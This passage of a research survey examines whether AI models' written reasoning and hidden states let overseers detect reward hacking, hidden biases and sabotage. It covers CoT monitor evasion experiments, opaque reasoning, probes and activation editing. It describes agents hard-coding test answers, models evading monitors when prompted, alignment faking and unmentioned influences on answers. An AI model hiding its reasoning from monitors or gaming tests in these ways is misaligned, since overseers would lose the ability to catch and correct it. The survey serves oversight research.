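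Part of that difference arose because the researchers had prompted the agents to look for exploits, and the agents' reasoning referred to that prompt. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports that the AUROC on the same data falls from 0.968 to 0.947 when the judge reads the reasoning but doesn't see the prompt. That leaves a gain of roughly 0.03 for the rest of the reasoning. The prompt matters more to an overseer who can tolerate few false alarms. With false alarms limited to 5%, the judge caught 82% of the hacks when it could see the prompt and 62% when it could not.

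The gain in these tasks is much smaller than the one Guan and colleagues describe, mainly because the judge does so well without seeing the agent's reasoning. An agent that hacks a command-line task usually has to type the commands that do it, and these appear in the action log. The reasoning adds more when the question is why an agent gave a particular answer, as with the professor's hint.

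## Whether reasoning that a task requires must reveal what shaped the answer

An overseer can learn from an agent's written reasoning why it gave an answer only if the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. Models often leave influences out, especially on easy questions that they could answer without reasoning. In July 2025, two overlapping groups of researchers argued that hard tasks are different, because the model can't do them without writing out its reasoning.

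### The argument from necessity

Any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the model's written text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually read this text, because models learn from human writing and keep using words in much the same way. They call this combination the externalized reasoning property and expect it to hold for sufficiently difficult tasks. The safety argument is that the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, probably require planning, which a monitor should be able to find in the text.

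Korbak and colleagues note that the property guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, so a model could write out the harmless part of a task and work out the incriminating part in its hidden states. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity, when a model has to think out loud to complete a task, from propensity, its tendency to do so when it doesn't have to. Either could explain why a model writes "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw, and they say it is unclear how much each has contributed to the success of monitoring so far. A model could lose the tendency, for example if its training penalized long reasoning, but it would be much harder for it to stop writing down steps it needs.

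In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues tested the argument. They thought earlier studies had found hints influencing answers without being mentioned because the models could work out the hinted answer internally and then write a justification for it, so they used hints that took work to follow. When following the hint required several steps of arithmetic, it never swayed the answer without being mentioned, according to Duzan and Cooper Stickland in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026). Emmons's group also prompted models to evade a monitor, and the models succeeded only if they received a detailed strategy or could try repeatedly.

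In the arithmetic test, the model needed its reasoning for what the monitor was looking for, but that will not always be the case. A coding agent may need to write thousands of words to discover that a task is too hard for it, then decide to hard-code the expected answers without needing to write any more. Its reasoning would then be necessary for the patch but might contain nothing about the cheating, much as reasoning can predict whether a program uses a loop without predicting whether it cheats.

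### Faithful reasoning and informative reasoning

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint that changed its answer. In the usual test, they add a hint to the prompt, keep the cases in which it changes the answer, and call the reasoning faithful only if it mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this standard is too strong, because treating an omission as unfaithfulness assumes that the network's computation can be read out cleanly as a step-by-step narrative.

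METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, takes a more practical view, comparing the written reasoning to a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning rather than a narrative about how it thinks. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor models. The experiments suggest that it might, even though the text doesn't contain everything that went into a decision.

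Faithfulness concerns how the reasoning Z relates to the computation behind the answer, while informativeness depends on the target Y and on who is reading, so reasoning can have either property without the other. In the math problems that Ferreira and colleagues studied, steps that did not lead to the model's answer were unfaithful, but the mismatch revealed that the model had used a hint. An agent might also describe accurately how it designed an algorithm, but that would not tell an overseer whether it had read a forbidden file.

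An overseer looking for sabotage can therefore use an incomplete account, as long as the sabotage is visible in it. An incomplete account is less useful for finding out what shaped the answer, because that takes much of what a faithful account would provide. A monitor might still infer an unmentioned cause from indirect signs in the text, but it would first have to learn those signs, probably from cases where researchers had added or removed the cause themselves.

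### How much a model can do without readable text

The necessity argument applies only to tasks that exceed what a model can do without writing its steps down. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. They calculate upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a version that a developer can determine from its plans before training a model. Among models with public weights, this version mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

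Slow growth supports the argument, but a model may come to use more of the depth it has. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure to be unaffected by prompting and ordinary post-training, so it cannot detect such a change. Duzan and Cooper Stickland came closer to measuring actual use. They gave models chains of facts, such as that a licensee operates an airline, that the licensee hires another firm for ground handling, and that this firm was fined for withholding overtime pay. They then lengthened the chain until models could no longer connect the airline to the fine without reasoning. Most of the seven models failed at six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not fail until 15.

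A model can also do more computation without adding serial depth. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared the answers 13 models gave immediately, with no reasoning, to those that followed irrelevant text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The text was identical for every question, so it held no information about any of them. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers rose from 72% to 82%. Several other models did not improve.

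One likely reason is that the network computes hidden states at every token, including irrelevant ones, so extra tokens let it do more computation in parallel. But fixed text can't carry a late layer's result back to an early layer, so the longest chain of dependent steps doesn't get longer. The result is compatible with what Korbak and colleagues say about long serial reasoning, but it shows that the amount of readable text is a poor measure of how much computation the model has done. Baherwani and colleagues don't attribute the whole gain to extra computation, because in one test the gain persisted when the model processed the irrelevant text without access to the question.

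Baherwani and colleagues also instructed Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product met an arithmetic condition, which it had to check without writing anything down. With the easiest condition, the irrelevant text raised its success on such cases from 34% to 45%, and its multiplication on the remaining problems did not get worse. These tasks are artificial, and the gains are small compared with those from ordinary reasoning. They do not claim that a model could evade a monitor this way in a realistic case of misbehavior.

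On easy questions, models may also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from the models' hidden states. A monitor read the reasoning up to the same point and either named the answer the model had reached or replied that the text did not yet indicate one.

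On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the forced answers and the probes often matched the final answer from the start, well before the monitor could name it. For example, when asked what people meant by "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90%.

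On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, all the methods instead started near chance and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how much the forced answers and the monitor improved from one part of the reasoning to the next. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on the easier test and only 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell much less, from 0.334 to 0.185, so the text does not always keep pace with the model on hard questions.

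The monitor's instructions may account for some of the gap on easy questions, because they discouraged it from solving the question itself. An overseer who only wanted to predict the answer could let the monitor solve the question. The early answers are a bigger problem for explanation, since text written after a model has settled on an answer is weak evidence of how it got there. Boppana and colleagues also found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to settle earlier, so a question that requires written reasoning from a small model may not require it from a large one.

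### Four levels of necessity

The model could do the relevant work without readable text in all these cases, so they don't refute the necessity argument. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues looked for failures in cases where the model does need its reasoning. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, distinguishes four levels of necessity, each stricter than the one before. In the table, a step is one pass through the network, which produces one token.

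| Level | What the model needs its reasoning for | Example: a coding agent that cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task and the cheat are both simple enough to do without reasoning |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The agent needs text to discover that the task is too hard, but not to decide to hard-code the tests |
| 2 | Processing the property that the monitor is looking for | The idea of cheating affects the agent's work on the task at various points, but no step is specifically about cheating |
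| 3.m | At least m consecutive steps devoted mainly to that property | The agent has to plan an elaborate cheat |

Bürger and colleagues think that the experiments by Emmons's group very likely reached Level 3.m and that most earlier demonstrations of failure were at Level 0.

Their score for Level 1, called M₁, applies OpenAI's minimal criterion for hints to any attribute in a prompt, such as a patient's age. Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of a particular answer with and without the attribute, and R is again the lower limit (p₁ − p₀) / p₁. If the reasoning presents the attribute as a reason in a share s of the answers given when it was present, then

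M₁ = min(1, s/R).

The score is defined only if p₁ − p₀ exceeds 0.08 and the model would give the same answer less than 1% of the time when forced to reply without reasoning. The 1% limit rules out the possibility that the model already had the answer and wrote its reasoning to justify it.

Few tasks meet this requirement. On a question with four options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time. Bürger and colleagues therefore chose difficult problems with many possible answers. In one, the model chooses among 10 thyroid conditions using 22 items from a patient's record. In another, it picks one of 48 diseases from an interview with a patient. In a third, it picks one of 14 Olympic sports from facts about an athlete.

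To measure an item's effect, the researchers deleted the sentence containing it and reran the model. They used two batches of 1,000 chains of reasoning for each condition, except where the first 200 chains without an item showed that it had little effect. As in OpenAI's revised method, they used one batch to determine whether the effect was large enough to count and the other to calculate the score.

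A second language model judged whether each chain used the item in its reasoning or only mentioned it. Mentions did not count because models often repeat the whole record before starting the diagnosis.

### Patient sex and thyroid disease

For Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, two items in the thyroid records scored close to zero: the patient's sex and a field called "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone). The model's reasoning almost never gave either as a reason, although sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses and the thyroxine field at least 24%. Both percentages are averages over only the patient cases in which the item had a large enough effect to qualify, so they don't describe thyroid patients in general.

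In a hypothetical case, the model reaches the right diagnosis in 50% of runs when the record states the patient's sex, in 40.5% when it doesn't, and almost never when it answers without reasoning. Then R is 0.19. If 1% of the correct runs give sex as a reason, M₁ is about 0.05.

Errors by the judge do not seem to explain the low scores. For each failure, the researchers read ten chains in which the judge had found no use of the item, and they agreed with the judge every time. Sex and age also scored well below 1 on the patient interviews. Results for the athletes' host city and for a family history of anemia pointed the same way but were not statistically significant.

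High scores from this method would mean less. It doesn't penalize false claims, so a model that listed every item as a reason would score perfectly. It also has to treat an item with a sizeable average effect as one of the main factors, when the item might only have changed the outcome in close cases. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

They offer three possible explanations for the missing reasons. Sex might subtly bias the reasoning toward one diagnosis. The model might use it implicitly, for example by applying women's normal range for a blood test without saying so. Or it might reason about sex explicitly in its hidden states. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these. Applying the right normal range would be good medicine, and few people would expect a doctor to mention it. But an overseer auditing the model for sex bias would miss the influence under any of the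 three explanations.

### Whether the influence bypasses the reasoning

A defender of the necessity argument could accept the thyroid results and say that the model can take sex into account without written reasoning. It might use the written reasoning to interpret the laboratory values, then adjust for sex only as it gives the diagnosis. The failure would then be at Level 1, where the argument gives no reason to expect success.

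Bürger and colleagues tested this with reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex. They cut each chain of reasoning at 20 evenly spaced points, made the model answer at each point, and found the earliest one after which the model's leading answer no longer changed. A later point would have been less useful because the text might already state the diagnosis by then.

From that point they asked for the answer again, this time with the patient's sex in the prompt. They kept the words of the reasoning and the hidden states that the network had already computed for those words. Sex could therefore affect the answer only directly from the prompt, after the reasoning had ended. The resulting change in the probability of the correct diagnosis is the direct effect.

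This direct effect averaged about 7% of the total effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine field. In the invented case, sex raises the rate of correct diagnoses by 9.5 percentage points, and less than one point of that would come from a last-moment adjustment. Most of the influence therefore enters while the model is reasoning, so the failure is at Level 2 or higher.

Including the patient's sex in the prompt may change the text the network writes, but it may instead change only the hidden states the network computes for the same text. The test blocks both effects at once. Researchers could separate them by keeping the words fixed and letting the network recompute the hidden states. A better monitor might learn to detect a change in wording, even when no sentence gives sex as a reason, but no monitor that reads only the text can detect a change confined to the hidden states.

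### Larger models and sustained reasoning

The thyroid results may not extend to sabotage, because an agent that plans sabotage has to think about it for some time. Bürger and colleagues tested small models, with at most 31 billion parameters, on harmless attributes whose influence was probably spread thinly over the reasoning. They themselves conjecture that reasoning will become monitorable at Level 3.m if m is large enough, except when training has pushed the model to hide its reasoning, the model has strong control over what it writes, or the reasoning has become illegible.

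The reply's point about size looks like its weakest part. Duzan and Cooper Stickland found similar omissions in seven reasoning models, including Opus 4.5. They asked each model to make everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and then repeated the request with an irrelevant remark, for example that one of the airlines had faced criticism over its labor practices. A GPT-5 monitor that read the reasoning and knew which remark to look for detected its influence in only 16% of the cases where the choice changed. When the user instead told the model to act on the remark and hide that it had done so, detection rose to 62%, because the instruction itself tended to appear in the reasoning.

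The same study included very hard exam questions, on which reasoning substantially improves accuracy. Each question followed worked examples whose correct answers were all in the same position, and this pattern changed some of the models' answers. For six of the seven models, the monitor caught 5% of the changed answers on average. For the seventh, Grok 3 Mini, it caught 75%. The questions had five options, so the chance of a lucky guess is far above the 1% limit that Bürger and colleagues set. The results are still evidence that the difficulty of a question isn't enough to make a model's written reasoning reveal what influenced its answer.

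Some influences show up without special effort. When a remark led a model to choose a different software library for a coding task, the monitor detected the influence 93% of the time. An overseer's instructions can make influences harder to detect. On the everyday choices, telling the models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing cut detection from 16% to 5% while barely reducing the remark's influence. A developer might well add such an instruction to make a model less biased, and would then have more trouble detecting the bias that remained.

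Duzan and Cooper Stickland also ran an experiment close to Level 3.m. They replaced the remark about an airline with one of their chains of facts scattered through the prompt, so a model had to reason to connect the airline to the fine. Detection on the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. It rose from 6% to 76% for Opus 4.5 but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini.

This fits the direction of the conjecture, but the monitor still missed about half of the changed choices, whereas Emmons's group found almost nothing missing. Limited access to the reasoning explains little of the shortfall, because the monitor saw only summaries for the Claude models but did worse with Grok, whose full reasoning it had. Chance may explain some of it. Bürger and colleagues point out that a model that samples its text at random can change its answer by chance, so a changed answer does not prove that the added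 fact influenced it. Duzan and Cooper Stickland limited this problem by screening for stable choices. They also showed that the models could not connect the airline to the fine without reasoning, but they did not show that every changed choice came from making that connection.

The other parts of the reply depend on what dangerous behavior requires, and Bürger and colleagues leave measuring that to future work. They describe two versions of a model that pretends to share its developer's goals during training. In one, the model has to reason at length about whether it is being trained. In the other, it detects this immediately and reasons about whether a difficult request is harmful, while a preference against being changed biases its decision. The second model never has to include a reasoning step about the pretense, just as Qwen3-8B may never have included one about the patient's sex.

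## What hidden states show that the text does not

If a patient's sex changes a network's hidden states but not the words of its reasoning, a monitor that reads only the words can't detect that influence. An overseer who runs the model can examine the hidden states, usually with a probe. An ideal overseer with the weights and the full text could recompute those states, so a probe can only make usable the information that a real overseer would otherwise struggle to extract.

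### Training a probe and choosing comparisons

Suppose an overseer wants to predict whether a model will get a math problem wrong. They run the model on a set of problems, grade the answers, and record the hidden state h at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the reasoning. A linear probe then estimates

P(wrong | h) = σ(w·h + b),

where w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the true grades. The model itself does not change.

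A hidden state can contain thousands of numbers, while the overseer may have only a hundred graded runs. A probe with more weights than examples can usually fit even random grades perfectly. Researchers therefore penalize large weights or compress the state into fewer numbers, and they test the probe on problems it has not seen. All the steps of a run have to stay together, in either the training data or the test data, because they resemble each other.

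If a simple probe scores well on new problems, the target can be decoded from the hidden state, but the problem alone might have been enough to predict it. Models make more mistakes on hard problems, and the hidden state reflects the problem from the start, so a probe could predict mistakes by detecting difficulty. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier work in which a linear probe predicted from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. An overseer can check for this by training another probe on the state before the reasoning begins, or by comparing several attempts at the same problem, which are all equally difficult.

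The probe also needs to be compared with a strong baseline that uses only the text. This baseline should have everything the network has processed so far, including the question, and the same graded examples as the probe. Otherwise the probe may outperform it only because the baseline was weak or lacked information, even though the text might contain the same information as the hidden states.

Another check is to replace the states with zeros or with states from other runs. If the probe still beats guessing, part of its success comes from something other than the states. Shuffling the labels can expose similar problems. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained a probe to predict which option a model would mention next on multiple-choice questions, at points where the next option was not its final answer. With shuffled labels, the probe was still right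 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, because models tend to discuss the options in order.

Testing on new data matters most when researchers have tried many layers and kept the best one. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, chose layers this way using 100 math problems. For one small model, the probe's AUROC was 0.918 in five-fold cross-validation on those problems but 0.724 on 200 separate problems. For a slightly larger model, the two scores were 0.953 and 0.956. The paper reports scores above 0.9 for five of its nine models, but it reports results on separate problems for only two of those five.

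### Predicting whether a model will refuse

Open reasoning models sometimes write in their reasoning that a request is illegal and that they should not answer it, then answer it anyway. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether hidden states predict the safety of a response better than the written reasoning does. They gave harmful requests to models that had become less safe after further training on math and science, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and had the model respond from there. An automated evaluator labeled each response safe or unsafe. A probe predicted this label from the last layer's hidden state at the end of a sentence, compressed to 50 numbers.

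The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for detecting safe responses from s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasoned for 500 tokens. The three columns are public sets of harmful requests.

| Reader | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the usual rate of safe responses | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the reasoning | 44 | 32 | 65 |
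| GPT-4.1-nano, without examples | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Classifier that looks for harmful content in the reasoning | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 69 | 71 | 74 |

The probe beat the best text-based monitor by 9 to 19 points. However, of the text-based monitors, only ModernBERT was trained on examples of how this model's reasoning relates to its responses. The classifiers were built to detect harmful text, not to predict whether a refusal would follow.

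Chan and colleagues also compared the probe with stronger readers, including GPT-4.1, which was given the same 100 labeled examples as the probe, and seven computer science graduate students. The probe beat them all, but the test used only 60 responses, of which perhaps 15 were safe. The students who studied the labeled examples did worse than those who didn't, and interviews suggested that they had relied on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. One said that studying the examples fully would have taken 20 hours, which is a practical reason to use a probe even if the text contains the same information.

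The probe's lead also depends on the model and the measure. On a model based on Llama 8B, the probe had the better F1 score, 58 to 52, but one of the harm classifiers led 61 to 54 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes every possible alarm threshold into account. The text readers' poor F1 on that model may therefore come partly from badly chosen thresholds, which an overseer could fix. On s1.1-7B, the probe led on both measures.

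The probe's F1 was about 50 before the model had written any reasoning, and it rose steadily to between 75 and 80 as the probe received more of the reasoning. The probe scored about as well from the request alone as most text readers did from the complete reasoning, though this comparison is rough because the scores come from different experiments.

A probe trained on complete reasoning also worked when applied partway through the reasoning, and did better than probes trained specifically to predict that far ahead. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model largely settles on its response early. The result could also mean that the probe is partly detecting which requests the model tends to refuse, since the request stays the same throughout the run.

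### Errors that a word count misses

Yuan and colleagues make a stronger claim, that models detect their own mistakes internally while expressing confidence in them. When asked to rate their confidence in their solutions to math problems from 1 to 5, models gave an average rating of 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, distinguished correct from wrong solutions much better, with an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 problems.

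In a test on 89 problems, the probe predicted errors from the first step of the solution with an AUROC of 0.787, which is 98% of the 0.800 it reached with the full solution. Guessing gives 0.5, so a fairer comparison counts only the part of each score above 0.5. By that measure, the first step provides 96% of the full solution's signal in this test, but only 63% of the signal behind the 0.953, which came from a different test.

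A classifier that read the text of the first step reached only 0.590, which is 0.197 lower. Yuan and colleagues present this gap as evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the text. But their text classifier only counted words, giving more weight to rarer ones, and ignored their order. Suppose one solution begins by stating that the first ten odd numbers add up to 100, and another that they add up to 110. A reader can find the error in the second by adding the numbers, but a word counter trained on 100 problems has no way to determine which total is right.

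The classifier is too weak a baseline to show that the text lacks the information. It used only word counts and apparently did not see the question, whereas the network had processed the question before it computed the state. The gap of 0.197 between the probe's score and the classifier's therefore combines information missing from the text, information that word counts can't capture, and clues to the question's difficulty. The gap is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the probe's score runs from 0.634 to 0.840.

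A better test would give the question and the first step to a strong language model, which could solve the problem itself and look for mistakes. Researchers could also run the same text through a different model and train a probe on that model's hidden states. If that probe predicted errors equally well, the original model's states would give no advantage in predicting them. Another option is to sample more outputs. When Yuan and colleagues had the model solve each problem five times and measured how often its answers agreed, they got an AUROC of 0.823 without reading any hidden states.

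One test did control for difficulty by comparing correct and wrong attempts at the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, across 18 problems that had both, the probe gave wrong attempts an average error score of 0.481 and correct ones 0.278. This is the paper's best evidence that the states reflect the particular attempt. The difference was much smaller for a 14-billion-parameter model (0.502 and 0.454), and it was reversed for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, though that could easily be chance. The test appears to use the probe on complete solutions, which already contain an answer that a strong reader could check. It doesn't show that the prediction from the first step reflects more than the problem's difficulty.

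### What the probe is reading

A probe that outperforms every reader of the text may still detect something other than what its label suggests. When a model compares several candidate answers, it names them in its text. Just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it. A probe for the final answer can therefore succeed because the model is about to write that answer, even if the model hasn't settled on it.

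To separate these possibilities, Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. In runs where the model mentioned a wrong candidate before reaching the right answer, they recorded the state one token before the wrong name. They then trained two readers of the same design on these states. The one that predicted the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while the one that predicted the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

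The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after.

A probe can also mislead by missing an answer that is present, so Han and colleagues tested theirs by adding a vector representing the correct answer to each state. The probe recovered the answer 97.5% of the time with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at a thirtieth. If the model had already chosen its answer and represented it in this form, the signal must have been very weak, but the model might have represented it in some other form.

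They found the opposite on ordinary multiple-choice questions. A reader of Qwen3-8B's states beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next option the model would mention. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the reader gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%. It could also predict the final answer before the model had mentioned any option, which is compatible with the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions. The two experiments differ in the model, the task, the positions and the reader, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes did not train properly.

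The choice of reader can also determine whether information seems to be present at all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, studied CODI models, which work through a problem in six hidden-state vectors instead of written steps. Each reader had to pick the model's eventual answer from four options. On a version built from GPT-2, a simple neural network was right 58.6% of the time when it read only the latest vector and 61.8% when it read all the vectors so far. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reached 73.8% with only the latest vector, which it processed together with each candidate answer. Changing the reader therefore improved accuracy about five times as much as giving the simple reader the earlier vectors.

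On another task, readers had to judge whether a given number appeared in the reference solution. A linear probe was right half the time, which is chance, while the transformer reader with all the vectors was right 76% of the time. Someone who tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the states lacked this information. With the states set to zero, a reader still picked the model's answer from the four options 36% of the time, because the options themselves contained some information about the answer.

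None of these readers saw the math problem, so the scores show what the states contain but not what they add for an overseer who has the input. Knowing the problem might help such an overseer less than expected, because the model got only about 42% of the new problems right. An overseer who solved a problem correctly would often still not know the model's answer.

Wang and colleagues also found that their readers were good at predicting which problems the model would get right, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.86. But when they tried to rank different continuations of the same problem, the correlation with the true success rates was only about 0.1. They split the chance of success from a state z on problem x into two parts:

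V(z) = μ(x) + ν(z),

where μ(x) is the average for the problem and ν(z) is how much better or worse this particular continuation is. A reader that detects only μ(x) can separate easy problems from hard ones but gives every continuation of a problem the same score. An overseer who knows the problem and the model's usual success rate on it already has μ(x), so only ν(z) would be new.

### A network that plans without writing

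Studying an agent that writes nothing avoids the question of what its text already reveals. Several groups have studied one such agent, a small network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error. In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. The network has no built-in procedure for searching through moves. It passes information through its three layers three times before each move.

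Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square of the board, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. The researchers got the labels by letting the agent finish the level. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that a layer holds for the square.

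These probes did far better than similar probes that read the visible board. Adding the eight neighboring squares to each probe's input helped the board probes considerably but barely improved the hidden-state probes. But a linear probe that reads only a small patch of the board has no information about a box on the other side, so this baseline is weak for the same reason as the word counter. Although the boards so far and the network's weights together determine the hidden states, the result shows that the network has already computed much of its route and stored it square by square, where a simple probe can read it.

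Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on hard levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. An overseer could use such a probe to see where the agent was about to push a box and stop the agent before it made an irreversible mistake.

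The hidden states also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan they read from its states was worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster than usual during it. When they made the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level, about three quarters of its early circles disappeared. The circles mostly seem to give the network more time to compute before the agent commits to a push.

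Both groups then edited the plan to see whether the agent would follow the new version. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one, then added the probe's vectors to the last layer's states so that the states represented the longer route. The agent took the longer route in 98.8% of walking tests and pushed a box along the longer route in 80.6% of box-pushing tests. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively.

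Taufeeque and colleagues edited the states on standard hard levels, usually for a single square, and found much weaker effects. The table compares how well each probe predicted the agent's behavior with how often an edit based on that probe changed the behavior as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
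| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The agent's own direction was fairly easy to read, but editing it had little effect. The success rate for box edits rises to 82.5% if an edit only has to be able to move the box in any other direction that doesn't obviously ruin the level. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that some edits failed because the states for other squares still contained the old plan. This may also explain why Bush and colleagues had more success, since they blocked the whole short route and repeated that edit at every step.

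Tracing how the network builds its plan gives stronger evidence than editing alone. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found groups of numbers in the hidden state that each represent pushing a box in one direction. The network's weights extend the planned path square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and put negative values at obstacles.

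### Predicting the output and causing it

A state can predict an output without helping to produce it. Suppose a model gets 80% of hard problems wrong and 10% of easy ones, and one number in its hidden state is high whenever the problem is hard. A probe could use that number to predict errors, because the problem's difficulty causes both. But if nothing later in the network uses the number, resetting it would leave every answer unchanged. In the notation of causal inference, where Z is the number and O is the output, P(O|Z=z) depends on z but P(O|do(Z=z)) does not, with do(Z=z) meaning that someone sets Z to z.

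Replacing a network's whole hidden state will often change its output, because the network computes its output from its hidden states. It is harder to tell whether the particular feature that a probe reads has any effect. Yuan and colleagues argue that the feature their probe reads is a symptom of errors and does not cause them. When they removed the probe's direction from the states during generation, accuracy improved by at most 4 percentage points. Equally mixing the states with those from a correct solution reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to zero, but this is weak evidence about causes because the edit may simply have damaged the network's computation.

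They also generated 12 solutions to each problem and picked the one with the lowest predicted chance of error. With Qwen2.5-3B, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for picking the most common answer. This tests whether the probe can rank attempts at the same problem, and the poor result suggests that much of the probe's success comes from telling easy problems from hard ones. The experiment doesn't test causation, because it leaves the states unchanged. Luo and colleagues report a similar gap between detecting an error and fixing it. Their probe estimated fairly accurately whether a solution would succeed, but having the model ask and answer questions at doubtful points made correct solutions wrong about as often as it fixed wrong ones.

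Editing can work when researchers know which states to use. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, recorded a model's hidden states while it reasoned in writing. They then asked the same question without allowing reasoning, and replaced the last state of the prompt with one of the recorded states. With Llama 3.1 8B, about 17% of replacements led to the right answer. For each question, they averaged the successful states, subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones, and rotated the prompt's last state to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, higher than the 69% the model reached by reasoning in writing. When they instead used a single direction averaged over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

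Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answers to sort the states, so an overseer who doesn't know the answer couldn't build these directions. They showed that putting such states into another run can cause a correct answer, but not what caused the answer in the original run. Some of the original chains containing these states ended in a wrong answer.

A state can also cause one output and have little effect on another. When a model was about to name one candidate, Han and colleagues replaced its state with the state from when it was about to name a different one. The model then wrote the second name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. They treat this result as exploratory because they had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as no effect.

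Similarly, in the example of the professor's hint, a probe that detects the hint in the hidden state adds nothing for an overseer who can see the hint in the prompt. To find out whether the hint decided the answer, the overseer would have to remove the hint's trace from the state without damaging the rest, then check whether the model still answers D.

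## What tool-call logs explain about an agent's result

Anyone who runs an agent can log its tool calls and the responses to them, while few overseers can edit its hidden states to find out what caused a result. The log is especially useful when a task fails and the final answer shows only that it failed.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents whose trip itinerary failed the evaluator's check. According to the log, the lodging agent listed several properties from step 73 onward and entered each nightly price as the total for two nights. The planning and checking agents reused the figure. A later step corrected an arithmetic error in the food and activities budget but left the lodging total at half its true amount.

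An agent could produce the same itinerary because a booking site returned the wrong price or because the agent recorded the right price incorrectly. An overseer with only the request and the itinerary can't tell which happened, but one with the log can compare the site's response with what the agent recorded. Even an ideal overseer with the network's weights can't always work out the site's response from the request.

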